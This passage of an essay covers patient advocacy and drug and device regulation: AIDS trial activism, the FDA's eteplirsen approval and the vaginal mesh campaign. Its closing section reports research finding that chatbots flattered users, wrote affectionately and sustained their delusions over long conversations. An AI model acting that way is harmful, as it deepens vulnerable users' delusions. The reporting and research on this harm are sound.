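TAG wanted so many participants because AIDS drugs seemed to have small or moderate effects, which ordinary trials miss. Suppose 10% of patients on placebo die, compared with 8% of those on the drug. In a trial with 500 people in each group, that means 50 deaths against 40, a difference that could be luck. With 6,000 in each group, it means 600 against 480, which is very unlikely to be luck.

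Other activists were furious. More than 50 organizations united to defend accelerated approval, according to *Protease Inhibited*, an article in POZ, a magazine for people with HIV. Many feared losing access to a promising drug. Delaney had argued in 1991 that few patients would stay in a trial for two or three years while better drugs came along. Defenders of accelerated approval also argued that long trials would drive small companies out of AIDS research.

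Recruitment would have been a serious problem too. By ACT UP's count, only about 7,000 Americans had joined an AIDS trial by 1989, and the new trial would have needed more than twice that number.

Roche rejected the large trial. TAG had meanwhile set out milder conditions, which Harrington restated in *Position Paper on Accelerated Approval for Invirase Brand Saquinavir* (1995). Trials measuring survival or disease-free time had to be well under way, though not necessarily finished, and the company had to provide the drug to patients outside trials. Early in 1995 the rival groups jointly petitioned for a program to provide that access. TAG eventually supported accelerated approval, and the FDA granted it in December 1995 for use in combination with older drugs. Over 16 weeks, patients on such combinations had gained an average of 30 to 40 CD4 cells.

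POZ's *Roche Trap* reports that Harrington later charged that the licensed dose was too low to suppress HIV well and could quickly make the virus resistant. He also accused Roche of withholding the data. If he was right, TAG had good reason to want more than one dose tested. But that does not mean patients should have waited for the large trial. Drug combinations that controlled HIV arrived around 1996, when even a two-year trial would barely have been ending.

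### Access and answers

Patient groups still cite ACT UP when they ask the FDA to approve drugs on less evidence. In The Nation's *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a veteran of the movement argues that these groups remember only half of what the movement wanted. The activists' slogan became "Access AND answers", and the parallel track was meant to provide both by giving patients the drug free while the trial continued. Permission to sell a drug is the one reward the FDA can offer a company for finishing its trials, so the agency should not grant it too early. The article mainly criticizes the Promising Pathways Act, a bill that would allow sales without even the surrogate evidence that accelerated approval requires. Approving a drug on weak evidence is risky, as critics of the FDA's decision on eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, have argued.

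Supporters of faster access have long replied that a dying patient may lose more by waiting than by taking a useless drug, and should be free to choose. In 1988, the Heritage Foundation's *Red Tape for the Dying* used AIDS patients to make the conservative case against the FDA. Some activists agreed with that case. Reason's *Uneasy Access* describes a California group, Direct Action for Treatment Access, that backed a bill ordering the FDA to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases sooner. Supporters can also point out that a company can give patients an unapproved drug for free only if it can afford to, whereas insurers will help pay for an approved one.

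The historical record partly supports both readings. In 1988 ACT UP demanded access to drugs after Phase I, and some activists knowingly worked with conservatives who wanted a weaker FDA. But after a few years of experience with AZT and ddC, many of the same people asked for stronger evidence. A group that quotes ACT UP's 1988 demands should also explain why it disagrees with what TAG had learned by 1994.

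### Why officials listened

The activists had bargaining power partly because researchers needed people with AIDS to enroll in trials, take the right pills and stay until the end, and activists could tell them which trials patients would accept. Many activists had HIV or had lost friends to AIDS, so they cared both how soon they could get a drug and whether it worked. People whom an algorithm turns down for a job or a loan don't have this bargaining power, because the company can run the software without their cooperation.

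Drug-company money does not seem to have determined which side the groups took. Burroughs Wellcome, the maker of AZT, gave Project Inform $150,000 in 1992 and made small donations to TAG. Project Inform had recommended early treatment with AZT years before the grant. TAG accepted its donations but still said early treatment was unproven.

It also helped that the statisticians already had doubts about how researchers designed trials. Ellenberg recalled that the activists wanted "pretty much" what she and her colleagues wanted. The activists' specific objections to entry rules and endpoints gave the statisticians more to use against the investigators than appeals for sympathy would have.

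Finally, the officials had the authority to grant what the activists asked for. Fauci could back the parallel track without a new law, and the FDA wrote the 1988 procedures and the accelerated approval rules under its existing powers. The agency was much less able to make companies finish their follow-up trials. In theory it could withdraw a drug whose maker failed to confirm the benefit, but that would have taken one of the few HIV drugs on the market away from patients who had fought to get it.

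## Duchenne families write the regulator's guidance and campaign for a drug

AIDS activists helped bring about accelerated approval, which later became the best hope of families affected by Duchenne muscular dystrophy. About one boy in 4,000 is born with this fatal genetic disease. Mutations leave his muscles with almost no dystrophin, a protein that cushions muscle cells as they contract, so the muscles gradually waste away. Most patients need a wheelchair by their mid-teens. Later the heart and breathing muscles fail, and many die in their twenties.

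Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy (PPMD), an American patient group that Pat Furlong founded and leads, spent more than a decade explaining Duchenne to regulators. In 2014 it wrote a draft of the FDA's advice to drug companies. Two years later, Duchenne families campaigned for a drug called eteplirsen, and the FDA approved it over the objections of the scientists who had reviewed it.

### Drafting the guidance

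In July 2013 PPMD met FDA officials, including Janet Woodcock, director of the agency's drug center. PPMD wanted guidance for companies on how to test Duchenne drugs. The officials said they had neither the time nor the resources to write guidance for many of the rare diseases that needed it. But the agency's rules allow outsiders to propose a draft, and the officials invited PPMD to submit one.

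More than 80 people worked on the draft over about six months. A steering committee divided the work among seven working groups, most with six to eight members:

- benefits and risks
- diagnosis
- the natural course of the disease
- trial design
- laboratory measures from muscle biopsies
- measures that need no biopsy, such as scans
- the families' most urgent demands

Every group had to include patient advocates, Duchenne experts and people from drug companies, with at most three company members. Another 40 volunteers checked that the text reflected patients' views. PPMD also asked HIV activists for advice. After nearly 50 revisions, it submitted a 47-page document in late June 2014. The six FDA guidances it had used as models averaged 15 pages.

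PPMD's board approved the project's funding, which covered a management firm and a professional writer. Group members worked unpaid for at least four to six hours a month. Companies had influence through their seats in the groups, and the limit on those seats was fairly loose, since three company members could be half of a group of six. The groups discussed whether trials could replace placebo patients with records of untreated boys, and whether a rise in dystrophin should count as evidence that a drug works. Companies developing Duchenne drugs had a lot to gain from the answers.

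The FDA published its own draft in June 2015, the first time an advocacy group's proposal had preceded FDA guidance. The FDA (2015) wrote that it had carefully considered the proposal and the public comments on it. The final version followed in February 2018. Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, said PPMD's draft had helped inform both versions, in a statement reproduced in Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Publishes Finalized Duchenne Guidance for Drug Development* (2018).

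These acknowledgments are good evidence that the FDA used the draft, but they don't show which recommendations it accepted. Unlike the draft, the FDA's guidance covered Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease of the same gene, as well as women who carry a mutation and have symptoms. By 2018 the agency wanted guidance to be concise and free of "lengthy narratives", so it probably had little room for much of PPMD's 47 pages. In their cover letter, the families also asked for routine newborn screening, which was outside the subject of the guidance.

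PPMD could supply draft guidance that the FDA had no staff to write. Only the FDA could make it official, and even then it was not binding.

### What carers could tell the FDA

PPMD had also surveyed more than 100 people caring for someone with Duchenne. The researchers described hypothetical treatments and asked the carers to pick the best and worst feature of each. For example, a treatment might slow muscle weakness, cause nausea and carry a small risk of a dangerous heart rhythm. If most carers pick the slower weakening as the best feature and the nausea as the worst, they evidently fear the heart risk less than a doctor might expect. Repeating the question with different combinations of features shows how much risk carers would accept for a given benefit.

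The carers would accept a risk of serious side effects from a treatment that stopped or slowed muscle weakness, even if it didn't lengthen life. A laboratory could not have discovered this, and a regulator might well have wrongly assumed that survival mattered most. The survey also gave the FDA more representative evidence than testimony from parents who could travel to a hearing, although it recorded carers' preferences rather than the boys'.

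People affected by an AI system could provide similar evidence without seeing any company records. Benefit claimants, for example, could tell a regulator whether a wrongful refusal harms them more than a long delay.

However, the carers were accepting risk for a benefit that the survey asked them to assume. Their answers could help the FDA decide whether slower weakening was worth a given risk, but not whether a particular drug slowed the weakening, which was the main question in the dispute over eteplirsen.

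### Twelve boys and two ways of measuring dystrophin

To make dystrophin, a cell copies the gene, joins segments of the copy called exons, and reads the result three letters at a time. If a mutation removes some exons and the number of missing letters is not a multiple of three, the cell groups all the later letters wrongly and cannot make a working protein. Eteplirsen, from the Massachusetts company Sarepta Therapeutics, makes the cell leave out exon 51 as well. In about 13% of patients, this restores the correct grouping, and the cell can make a shortened dystrophin like that of people with Becker muscular dystrophy.

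Sarepta's main study had 12 patients. For 24 weeks, four took a placebo, four a lower dose and four a higher dose. After that, all 12 took the drug for more than four years. In 2013 the researchers published a paper reporting a large rise in dystrophin, and Sarepta promoted it in a press release.

The FDA has since published its internal file on the drug. It includes opposing memos from Woodcock and Ellis Unger, who ran the office responsible for neurology drugs, and *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), the acting chief scientist's review of their dispute. By then both sides agreed that the 2013 results were unreliable. An FDA team had visited the laboratory in 2014, and Retraction Watch's *Amid controversial Sarepta approval decision, FDA head calls for key study retraction* quotes Unger's description of what it found. A single technician had read the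 faintly stained images on an old monitor in a room with windows, and had to stop around midday when the light became too bright.

Three pathologists then reread the stored images without knowing which patient or date they came from. They found more dystrophin in the boys on the lower dose but not in those on the higher dose, and no increase in the four who had switched from placebo.

The paper had also used a generous measure, which counted a muscle fibre as positive if it contained any visible dystrophin. After 180 weeks of treatment, 17.4% of fibres were positive, but the boys had on average only 0.93% of the normal amount of dystrophin, as measured by a test called a Western blot. Just three of the 11 boys biopsied at that point also had a usable sample from before treatment, so it was hard to say how much of that small amount was new.

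At 24 weeks, eteplirsen had not improved the distance the boys could walk in six minutes, the study's main clinical goal. So Sarepta compared the treated boys with untreated patients from other records. *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* (Brennan, 2016) reports that after four years, two of the treated boys could no longer walk, compared with 10 of 13 untreated boys.

The difference is impressive, but a walking test depends on effort, and boys who believe they are on a promising drug may try harder or keep going longer. Unger compared the study with a heart operation from the 1990s in which surgeons used a laser to make channels in the heart muscle. Patients could exercise for much longer afterwards, and the improvement sometimes lasted more than a year. When researchers later tested the operation against a sham procedure, it worked no better than the sham.

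### The hearing and the votes

On 25 April 2016 an FDA advisory committee met to consider eteplirsen. Hundreds of supporters came, and 52 people spoke in the public session, nearly all in favour. *This Rare Children's Disease Drug Is Pitting Patients Against the FDA* (Mukherjee, 2016) quotes one young patient as saying, "FDA, please don't let me die early!"

The committee voted 7 to 3, with three abstentions, that the clinical results were not substantial evidence that the drug worked. The question for accelerated approval was whether the drug raised dystrophin to a level "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, and the committee voted 7 to 6 that it did not.

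The second vote went 7 to 6 against, but three of the six votes in favour came from the consumer representative and the two patient representatives. The ten experts voted 7 to 3 against. Patient representatives know best what an extra year of walking is worth, but that gave them no special insight into whether so little dystrophin would provide one.

Better evidence on dystrophin came after the hearing. In June the FDA asked Sarepta to analyse biopsies from another trial, taken from the same muscle before treatment and after 48 weeks. Woodcock wrote that the agency expected to approve the drug within four business days if the biopsies showed a "meaningful increase" in dystrophin.

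Among the 12 boys with usable samples, dystrophin rose by an average of 0.22% to 0.32% of the normal level, depending on how the analysts treated readings too low to measure. Only one boy gained more than 1% of the normal level. The rise was statistically significant, so eteplirsen was having some effect on the muscles, but Woodcock and Unger disagreed about whether the effect was big enough to matter.

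### The case for approval

Woodcock decided that it was. She argued that the FDA works hard to avoid approving a useless drug but pays little attention to the opposite mistake, "failing to approve a drug that actually works", which mostly hurts patients. She thought this second mistake could be worse in a fatal childhood disease with no approved treatment. Congress had told the agency in 2012 to be flexible about accelerated approval, and the programme would have no purpose if it approved only drugs that were certain to work.

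Woodcock also argued that because a lack of dystrophin causes Duchenne, a drug that restores some of it acts on the disease itself. The reviewers cited experts who thought patients needed about 10% of the normal level to benefit. She replied that this figure probably came from older staining methods, which gave higher readings than a Western blot, and that patients with levels between 3% and 10% ranged from severely to mildly affected.

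Her best example was a group of boys with a particular kind of mutation who keep walking about two years longer than other Duchenne patients. Their cells sometimes skip an exon without any drug and make traces of dystrophin. A Western blot had detected no dystrophin in four such patients. If so little dystrophin can keep boys walking two years longer, raising it by a fraction of a percentage point might also help.

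A treatment could be worthwhile without turning Duchenne into a mild disease. Unger agreed that six more months of walking would be extremely valuable. Eteplirsen had also caused few side effects, and Sarepta had further trials under way or planned. Woodcock acknowledged that the 12-patient study was badly flawed but did not want to hold its flaws "against the patients".

Finally, she told the review board that Sarepta "needed to be capitalized". She expected the company to run out of money to study eteplirsen and related drugs if it didn't get an approval. A company's finances are not a legal reason to approve a drug, and the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, later said he was satisfied that she had decided on the science, according to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval After Eteplirsen*. But her concern was reasonable, because only 600 to 1,300 Americans could use the drug and other companies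 were unlikely to enter the market quickly.

### The case against

Unger agreed that dystrophin was the right thing to measure and that the second trial had measured it properly, but he thought the increase, about three parts in a thousand, was far too small. Dystrophin is a structural protein, so a trace of it supports very little, whereas a trace of an enzyme can process a great deal of material. He compared the increase to clearing 1/32 of an inch from a pavement under ten inches of snow.

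He also did not think anyone could relate such small amounts to the published cases. Five experienced laboratories had tested the same samples and got widely different results, especially at low levels. Sarepta's chief executive had warned the committee not to compare the company's measurements with older ones. In the 12-patient study, three of the five boys who had best kept their ability to walk had almost no dystrophin.

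The dose was probably too low as well. In monkeys, raising the dose from 5 to 40 milligrams per kilogram had made little difference to exon skipping, while raising it to 320 had increased skipping more than tenfold in some muscles. Sarepta was seeking approval for 30 milligrams per kilogram. The reviewers thought boys could safely try at least 200 under proper monitoring.

Unger feared that approval would do harm even if the drug itself was safe. Many boys received their weekly infusions through implanted catheters, which can cause serious infections. Some families might stop giving steroids, which do slow the disease, and boys already taking eteplirsen might be unwilling to stop in order to test something better. He wrote that the FDA had never managed to withdraw a drug on the grounds that its maker failed to confirm the benefit after accelerated approval.

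He proposed that Sarepta randomly assign the boys in its current trial to the existing dose or a much higher one, and meanwhile supply the drug to other patients at cost. This was close to the parallel track that AIDS activists had devised. The trial would have tested the dose that seemed most likely to work, and every boy in it would have received the drug. The main objection is Woodcock's worry about Sarepta's finances, since selling a drug at cost doesn't pay for much research.

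Unger had the better argument about the evidence. Nobody knew how much dystrophin a boy needed, so a tiny increase might have helped, but the law required a reasonable likelihood of benefit. Woodcock took the same uncertainty as a reason to be flexible. Her argument about the harm of rejecting a good drug was stronger, and the families' preferences deserved real weight on that question.

### How the decision was made

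Unger's office would normally have made the decision, and it would have rejected the drug. The reviewers unanimously opposed approval, but Woodcock overruled them in July 2016, and Unger appealed.

Borio and the review board found that he had received an adequate chance to present his views, so they did not recommend sending the case back to Woodcock. But they were troubled that she had made her preference clear almost from the start, and they urged Califf to review the science himself or appoint a panel of experts. Borio added her own opinion that the data did not support approval.

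Califf deferred to Woodcock in a memo of 16 September. He wrote that overruling a center director would be appropriate only if the data could not support her decision, and that this was a matter of "reasoned expert opinion and judgment", BioPharma Dive reported. According to Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval*, he also said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. But he suggested discussing whether to correct or retract the 2013 paper, whose lead researcher insisted its data were valid. The FDA approved eteplirsen on 19 September, and Sarepta priced it at around $300,000 a year.

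The families had put a lot of pressure on the agency. Unger alone received 2,792 emails urging approval. Woodcock took the review team to between six and twelve meetings with Duchenne groups, often with boys and their parents present, and one reviewer called the meetings "intense", "personal" and "intimidating". John Jenkins, who headed the FDA's Office of New Drugs, complained in an email to Califf that Woodcock had also often talked privately with the company and the Duchenne community and, as far as he knew, had not recorded what they discussed. He also blamed her for the lack of a new randomized trial. Undark's *FDA Documents Reveal Depths of Internal Rancor Over Drug's Approval Process* (2017) published the email.

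It is less clear that the pressure changed Woodcock's mind. She had long thought the reviewers were too conservative about accelerated approval, and she told the board that in 2014 she was already leaning towards approving eteplirsen. But by her own account, she became involved partly because the 2013 paper had aroused public interest. So the campaign probably mattered most because it helped move the decision from an official who would have refused approval to one inclined to grant it.

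### The ESSENCE trial

Accelerated approval required Sarepta to keep studying eteplirsen. A better test of whether a small rise in dystrophin helps patients came from two related drugs, golodirsen and casimersen, which skip exons 53 and 45. The FDA gave them accelerated approval in 2019 and 2021, again because they raised dystrophin.

The confirmatory trial, called ESSENCE, enrolled 228 boys aged 6 to 13, according to NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026); Sarepta's letter to families gives 225. Two-thirds received weekly infusions of whichever drug suited their mutation, and the rest received a placebo. After 96 weeks the researchers compared how fast the two groups could climb four steps.

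The treated boys did better by 0.06 steps per second, with a P value of 0.309. If the drugs did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about 31% of such trials. The usual threshold for significance is 5%, though NeurologyLive calls the result a narrow miss. The treated boys did not do significantly better in the walking tests either, but their dystrophin rose by more than chance could plausibly explain. CD4 counts had similarly misled AIDS researchers by improving in patients who did not live any longer.

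ESSENCE does not prove that the drugs are useless. Duchenne progresses at very different speeds in different boys, which can hide a small benefit, and 96 weeks may be too short to show one. Sarepta also reported a meaningful slowing of the disease once it left out about 23 boys who had entered the trial during the COVID-19 pandemic, 43% of whom had missed consecutive doses. There is a sensible reason to leave out boys who missed treatment, but they made up only about ten of the 23, so the analysis also dropped a dozen or so who had not missed consecutive doses. A company that analyses its results in several ways is also more likely to find one that looks good, so Sarepta's finding still needs to be tested in another trial.

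Woodcock had predicted that approving eteplirsen would not compromise the trials meant to confirm its benefit. The sister drugs partly support her prediction, since Sarepta finished ESSENCE while both were on sale. But the trial took nearly nine years, and the results came out four years after one drug's approval and six years after the other's.

Sarepta has asked the FDA to convert both accelerated approvals into ordinary ones, relying on ESSENCE and on records of patients who took the drugs outside trials. The agency aims to decide by 28 February 2027. It could also withdraw the drugs for lack of a confirmed benefit.

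### Shared hopes and company money

Drug makers commonly give money to patient groups, and any donation from Sarepta would be a good reason to look harder at what a Duchenne group said about eteplirsen. But families had reason to want the drug approved even if Sarepta gave them nothing. A boy of ten who was starting to lose the ability to walk might be in a wheelchair before a two-year trial ended. His parents had no approved drug to turn to, and eteplirsen seemed safe. They wanted him to have it, so they wanted the approval that Sarepta needed to sell it.

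This makes capture hard to detect, because a group that agrees with a company may or may not have been influenced by the company's money. A better test is what the group does when its members' interests diverge from the company's, for instance over the drug's price or over a trial that might show the drug doesn't work. The Treatment Action Group passed such a test in 1994, when it asked for a much larger trial of saquinavir than Roche wanted to run.

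PPMD's record on ESSENCE is mixed. *Sarepta Announces Completion of ESSENCE Trial for Exon 45 & 53 Skipping* (Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy, 2025) told families plainly that the trial had missed its main goal and that the FDA could withdraw the drugs. But it relayed Sarepta's analysis excluding boys from the pandemic period, writing that the data "demonstrated" a meaningful slowing of the disease, while NeurologyLive wrote only that they suggested one. When the FDA agreed to review Sarepta's applications, Furlong praised the agency's "regulatory adaptability".

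Public Citizen, which accepts no company money, opposed the approval of eteplirsen. Michael Carome, who by then directed the group that had sued over aspirin, said Woodcock had "eviscerated longstanding procedures" at the FDA. His organization represents consumers in general, who lose if the agency's standards fall, whereas the Duchenne families would lose most if a drug that worked never reached them. The two groups could therefore disagree even if neither had taken money from Sarepta.

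Sarepta could also influence the families without donations, because most of what they knew about eteplirsen in 2013 came from the company and its researchers. That information was wrong. Unger wrote that the paper and the press release had raised "wildly unrealistic expectations", and that Sarepta then cited those expectations as the reason it could no longer run a placebo-controlled trial. The parents who wrote to the FDA were sincere, but many had based their view of the drug on results that independent pathologists could not reproduce.

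## Vaginal mesh: injured patients document harm that official reporting missed

British women with vaginal mesh implants knew of injuries that published research had barely measured, and many of their doctors didn't believe them. Unlike the Duchenne parents, the women did not depend on a company for their information.

Vaginal mesh is a net, usually made of polypropylene plastic, that surgeons implant to support organs in the pelvis. It treats two conditions common after childbirth. In pelvic organ prolapse, the womb, bladder or bowel sags into the vagina. In stress urinary incontinence, urine leaks when a woman sneezes or laughs, or in severe cases when she stands up.

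### An operation that spread before the trials

Colposuspension, the older operation for incontinence, was major surgery. The surgeon stitched the front of the vagina to a ligament behind the pubic bone to lift the neck of the bladder, and the patient stayed in hospital for several days. A mesh sling was much quicker to insert. One such sling, the tension-free vaginal tape from Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon, went on sale in Britain in 1998. By 2001, inserting it was the country's most common operation for incontinence, according to *First Do No Harm* (2020), the report of the Independent Medicines and Medical Devices Safety Review. This government-appointed inquiry is known as the Cumberlege review after its chair, Baroness Julia Cumberlege.

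A randomised trial comparing the tape with colposuspension came out only in 2002, funded by Ethicon. *Impact of a mid‐urethral synthetic mesh sling on long‐term risk*, a later national cohort study, notes that the trial followed patients for six months and found similar effectiveness and a similar risk of complications. Six months is long enough to find out whether a woman still leaks urine, but too short to show much about what a permanent implant will do to her over ten years.

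British rules did not require more. Medicines had to pass tests of safety and efficacy before sale, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had no part in checking devices before they reached the market. The usual argument for lighter rules is weak for permanent implants. It holds that manufacturers keep altering devices, so a newer version may already be on sale when a long trial ends, but the old version stays in the patient.

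Because the operation seemed so easy, surgeons offered it to women whose symptoms they would not previously have treated with surgery. The number of mesh slings implanted each year in the English National Health Service (NHS) rose to 16,000 in 2009.

### Why nobody added up the injuries

Some women knew something was wrong as soon as they recovered from the anaesthetic. Others had no trouble for years, until they developed chronic pain or the mesh eroded (wore through into the vagina or another organ). In an Australian lawsuit, Ethicon's expert witness conceded that the company had known since it first sold the devices that pain and erosion could begin many years after surgery.

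By that time a woman was often seeing a different doctor, who might not know she had mesh. Some women did not know themselves. The medical literature dealt mostly with short-term surgical results, so it gave doctors little reason to suspect the implant. The Cumberlege review describes a cycle in which doctors who did not recognize mesh injuries did not report them, so other doctors did not learn to recognize them either. One surgeon told a patient that he fitted hundreds of slings a year and she was the only one complaining. He may have believed this, because a patient dismissed by her surgeon is likely to see someone else about later problems.

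Official follow-up also measured the wrong outcome. The British Society of Urogynaecology judged incontinence surgery by whether a woman used fewer pads afterwards. Kath Sansom, a newspaper reporter, writes in *A mesh ‘audit’ is meaningless unless we have reliable data* that she was in extreme pain after her own mesh operation, yet it counted as a success because she used fewer pads. She believes most women also passed this test.

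### Sling the Mesh

Sansom started a support group, Sling the Mesh, in 2015. It grew from 20 members to almost 10,000 worldwide, according to the Women's Media Center's *Kath H. Sansom*. Within seven months the campaign had reached a summit in Westminster, according to the local newspaper Wisbech Standard's *The worst medical issue seen says MP supporting women's health campaign*. Other groups included Mashed up by Mesh and Meshies United, and many of their leaders were injured women too.

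Women who had each been the only patient complaining at a surgeon's clinic could compare their symptoms online. Sling The Mesh also surveyed its members. *PE1865/YYY*, the group's submission to the Scottish Parliament, reported that a quarter of those surveyed had considered suicide and six in ten had depression. A third had given up work, a quarter needed a stick to walk, and almost one in 14 needed a wheelchair or mobility scooter.

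The pad test could not detect these outcomes. Doctors and researchers learned from the survey which problems to ask about and that the injuries could be severe.

Members of Parliament took up the cause, and in a Commons debate transcribed by Streetguide, Emma Hardy credited Sansom and the group, many of whose members were watching from the gallery. The government had set up the Cumberlege review in February 2018 in response to patient-led campaigns, according to the review's report.

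### Numerators and denominators

The rate of harm is the number of people harmed divided by the number who had the operation. A patient group can find some, but never all, of the people harmed, and it has no way to count the women who had mesh and stayed well.

A patient group's survey percentages cannot fill the gap in official reporting, because injured women have much more reason to join than women who are well. Suppose 100,000 women have mesh, and 1% of the well women join a group out of curiosity or worry. The table compares two possibilities.

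| | If 5% are injured | If 10% are injured |
|---|---:|---:|
| Injured women | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of them who join | 50% | 25% |
| Injured members | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Members who are well | 950 | 900 |
| Injured share of the group | 72% | 74% |

The injury rate doubles from one column to the other, but the group's size and survey result barely change. Both survey results are far from the true injury rates.

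The group's size could not show that the official complication risk of 1% to 3% was wrong, because its members also include people from abroad and people with hernia or rectal mesh. In an April 2018 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Surgical Mesh* (2018), one MP compared that risk with the group's 6,000 Facebook members and concluded that "the numbers do not add up". The mistake was easy to make, since 3% of the roughly 100,000 women who had incontinence mesh on the NHS in England between 2007 and 2015 would be only 3,000.

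Researchers also treat a rise in reports as evidence of a rising complication rate. *When things go wrong*, a study of women's experiences, cites 3,979 reported complications from 2005 to 2010, most of them from the last three years of that period, as a sign that the complication rate was rising rapidly. The number of reports would also have risen if surgeons had implanted more mesh, or if more women had found out how to report an injury.

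### What hospital records added

The same MP also had a better figure, from *Complications following vaginal mesh procedures for stress urinary incontinence* (Keltie, Elneil and colleagues, 2017). The researchers used the database in which the NHS codes every hospital admission in England to identify 92,246 women who had a first mesh operation for incontinence between April 2007 and March 2015. They then searched for complications during the operation or within 30 days, and for later admissions when these women had more mesh surgery or treatment for a mesh complication.

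They found such problems in 9,020 of the 92,246 women, or 9.8%, which is at least three times the official risk. The rate was 8.7% among women who had no simultaneous surgery that might have affected the result.

The researchers thought that 9.8% was probably too low. The database did not cover complications that doctors treated entirely in outpatient clinics. Many women had also had their operations too recently for later complications to appear. Only 41% of the main group had more than five years of follow-up, but the calculation included the whole group in the denominator.

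The number of complications depended on which diagnoses the researchers counted. A code for chronic pain does not show what caused the pain, so Keltie and colleagues left such codes out unless the record tied them to the mesh. An analysis for the Scottish government included general diagnoses of pain and infection, as well as later prolapse surgery, and found readmission rates almost twice as high. The English method kept unrelated illness out of the count, but it probably missed many women whose main injury was pain, the complaint that had brought so many women to Sling the Mesh.

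But the 9.8% included some problems that soon passed, such as difficulty urinating straight after surgery. It also included about 1,450 women in the main group who later had another sling inserted, perhaps only because the first had not cured them. The figure therefore measures recorded complications and repeat surgery, and the rate of life-changing injury could be much lower.

The study also didn't compare mesh with other operations. Colposuspension can cause most of the same injuries, apart from erosion, so a woman choosing between it and mesh would need the injury rates for both.

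Patients still contributed to this research. Their representatives had described what worried them, and the researchers chose their outcomes accordingly.

### The pause and the Cumberlege review

In July 2018, after its first months of hearing from injured women, the Cumberlege review recommended that the NHS pause the use of mesh for incontinence except in special circumstances. NHS England and the health department agreed immediately. In 2017, the NHS had already restricted most prolapse mesh inserted through the vagina to research trials. The review set six conditions for ending the pause, including trained surgeons who operated regularly, a register of every operation, and specialist centres for injured women. Others had proposed all six before, but nobody had carried them out.

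The review called for the pause without knowing the true complication rate, and two years later it wrote that it knew "little more". It also acknowledged that it had heard from few women whose mesh had worked, and that some women wanted the operations to resume. The pause was still reasonable. Incontinence is seldom dangerous and has other treatments, whereas surgeons may be unable to remove mesh completely, so waiting for better evidence was the smaller risk. Justifying a permanent ban would have required comparing mesh with the alternatives, and the review did not recommend a ban.

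Its report came out in July 2020, after the team had met more than 700 people. It also covered Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test, and sodium valproate, an epilepsy drug that can harm a child in the womb. Cumberlege called the healthcare system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". Part of the explanation was that the NHS did not know how many women had received mesh, and that clinicians and patients sent far too few adverse event reports to the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme. Neither the MHRA nor NICE, the body that writes NHS treatment guidance, had evidence of the full range of harm, but both maintained that the benefits of mesh slings outweighed the risks.

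Women were telling their doctors about their injuries, so ignorance explains only part of the failure. The review found that doctors attributed pain to the menopause or "women's problems", and that fear of blame and litigation made the system slow to admit mistakes. Evidence-based medicine also ranks a patient's own account as the weakest kind of evidence. That ranking makes sense for estimating how often an injury happens, but it was a mistake to doubt, on the same grounds, that the injuries were happening at all.

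*The closing of the Review* (2020) lists the review's nine recommendations. The government gave its final response in July 2021, according to the lawyers Thompson and Rowe in *The Cumberlege Report "First do no harm"* (2021). The government apologized to the families and created the post of Patient Safety Commissioner, which Henrietta Hughes holds. By March 2025 England had nine specialist mesh centres, according to a minister in Parallel Parliament's *Surgical Mesh Implants* (2025). The health secretary had ordered a national database of implants in November 2019, before the report was finished. But the government rejected both a permanent agency to compensate people harmed by medicines and devices and separate payment schemes for the patients in the three cases.

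The review also recommended that doctors publicly declare their financial interests. The government has since planned a system for disclosing industry payments, but in July 2026 Sling The Mesh complained that the plan would leave out most of these payments (*Don't hide 70% of the money!*, 2026).

### Waiting for redress

The health department reopened the question of compensation in late 2022 by asking Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner, to examine the options. The *Hughes Report* (2024) covered mesh and valproate. In *Pelvic mesh scandal second anniversary Hughes report*, the MP Julian Lewis reminded the Commons that its first recommendation was an "ex-gratia redress scheme", under which the government would pay patients without admitting legal liability. Harmed patients would help design the scheme, which would pay in two stages.

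Two years later the government had still not responded to the report. On 31 March 2026 Wes Streeting (2026), as health secretary, promised Hughes a response "at the earliest opportunity within this parliament". The parliament could last until 2029. In June a minister said the government was still considering the report, according to Parallel Parliament's *Sodium Valproate and Surgical Mesh Implants* (2026).

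That month Hughes used her statutory powers to demand information about the government's plans by mid-July. The reply came on 2 December. According to the Patient Safety Commissioner's *Government’s long-awaited response on redress a missed opportunity* (2026), it contained no decision or firm timetable and left out details she had requested about ministers' meetings.

The post that the campaigners helped create gave them an official ally who could demand answers, but only ministers can set up and fund a compensation scheme. Lack of evidence is no longer the main obstacle, because ministers do not need an exact complication rate to compensate a woman whose records show that surgeons had to remove her mesh.

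### Delusions after long chatbot use

People who became deluded during long conversations with AI chatbots have begun to organize in much the same way. Etienne Brisson founded the Human Line Project, whose support group had around 200 members in January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). By March, the project had collected stories from 22 countries (*The Guardian*, quoted in Stephen, 2026). One of its moderators, Allan Brooks, is suing OpenAI.

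Members often find the group through the press. The moderator whom Michigan Public calls James contacted Brooks after reading about him, and the Pulitzer Center reports that a user of the chatbot Grok found an article about Brisson. The group's size therefore depends partly on how much journalists write about it, as well as on how many people are unwell.

Human Line has better material than a survey, because members can submit their chat logs. Stanford researchers used logs from 19 people, containing nearly 400,000 messages in total. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* quotes their finding that a user may start a delusion but "the chatbot acts as a flywheel" that keeps it going. Chatbots had encouraged users' sense of their own greatness and written to them affectionately, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.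 OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, though they are unlikely to have wanted these findings.

Logs can also help show whether the illness or the heavy use came first, much the same question the aspirin researchers faced. Someone already becoming psychotic may start talking to a chatbot all night. The messages are dated, so psychiatrists can look for signs of illness before the heavy use began. But 19 logs from people who became deluded cannot show how often this happens, or how their conversations differed from those of heavy users who stayed well.

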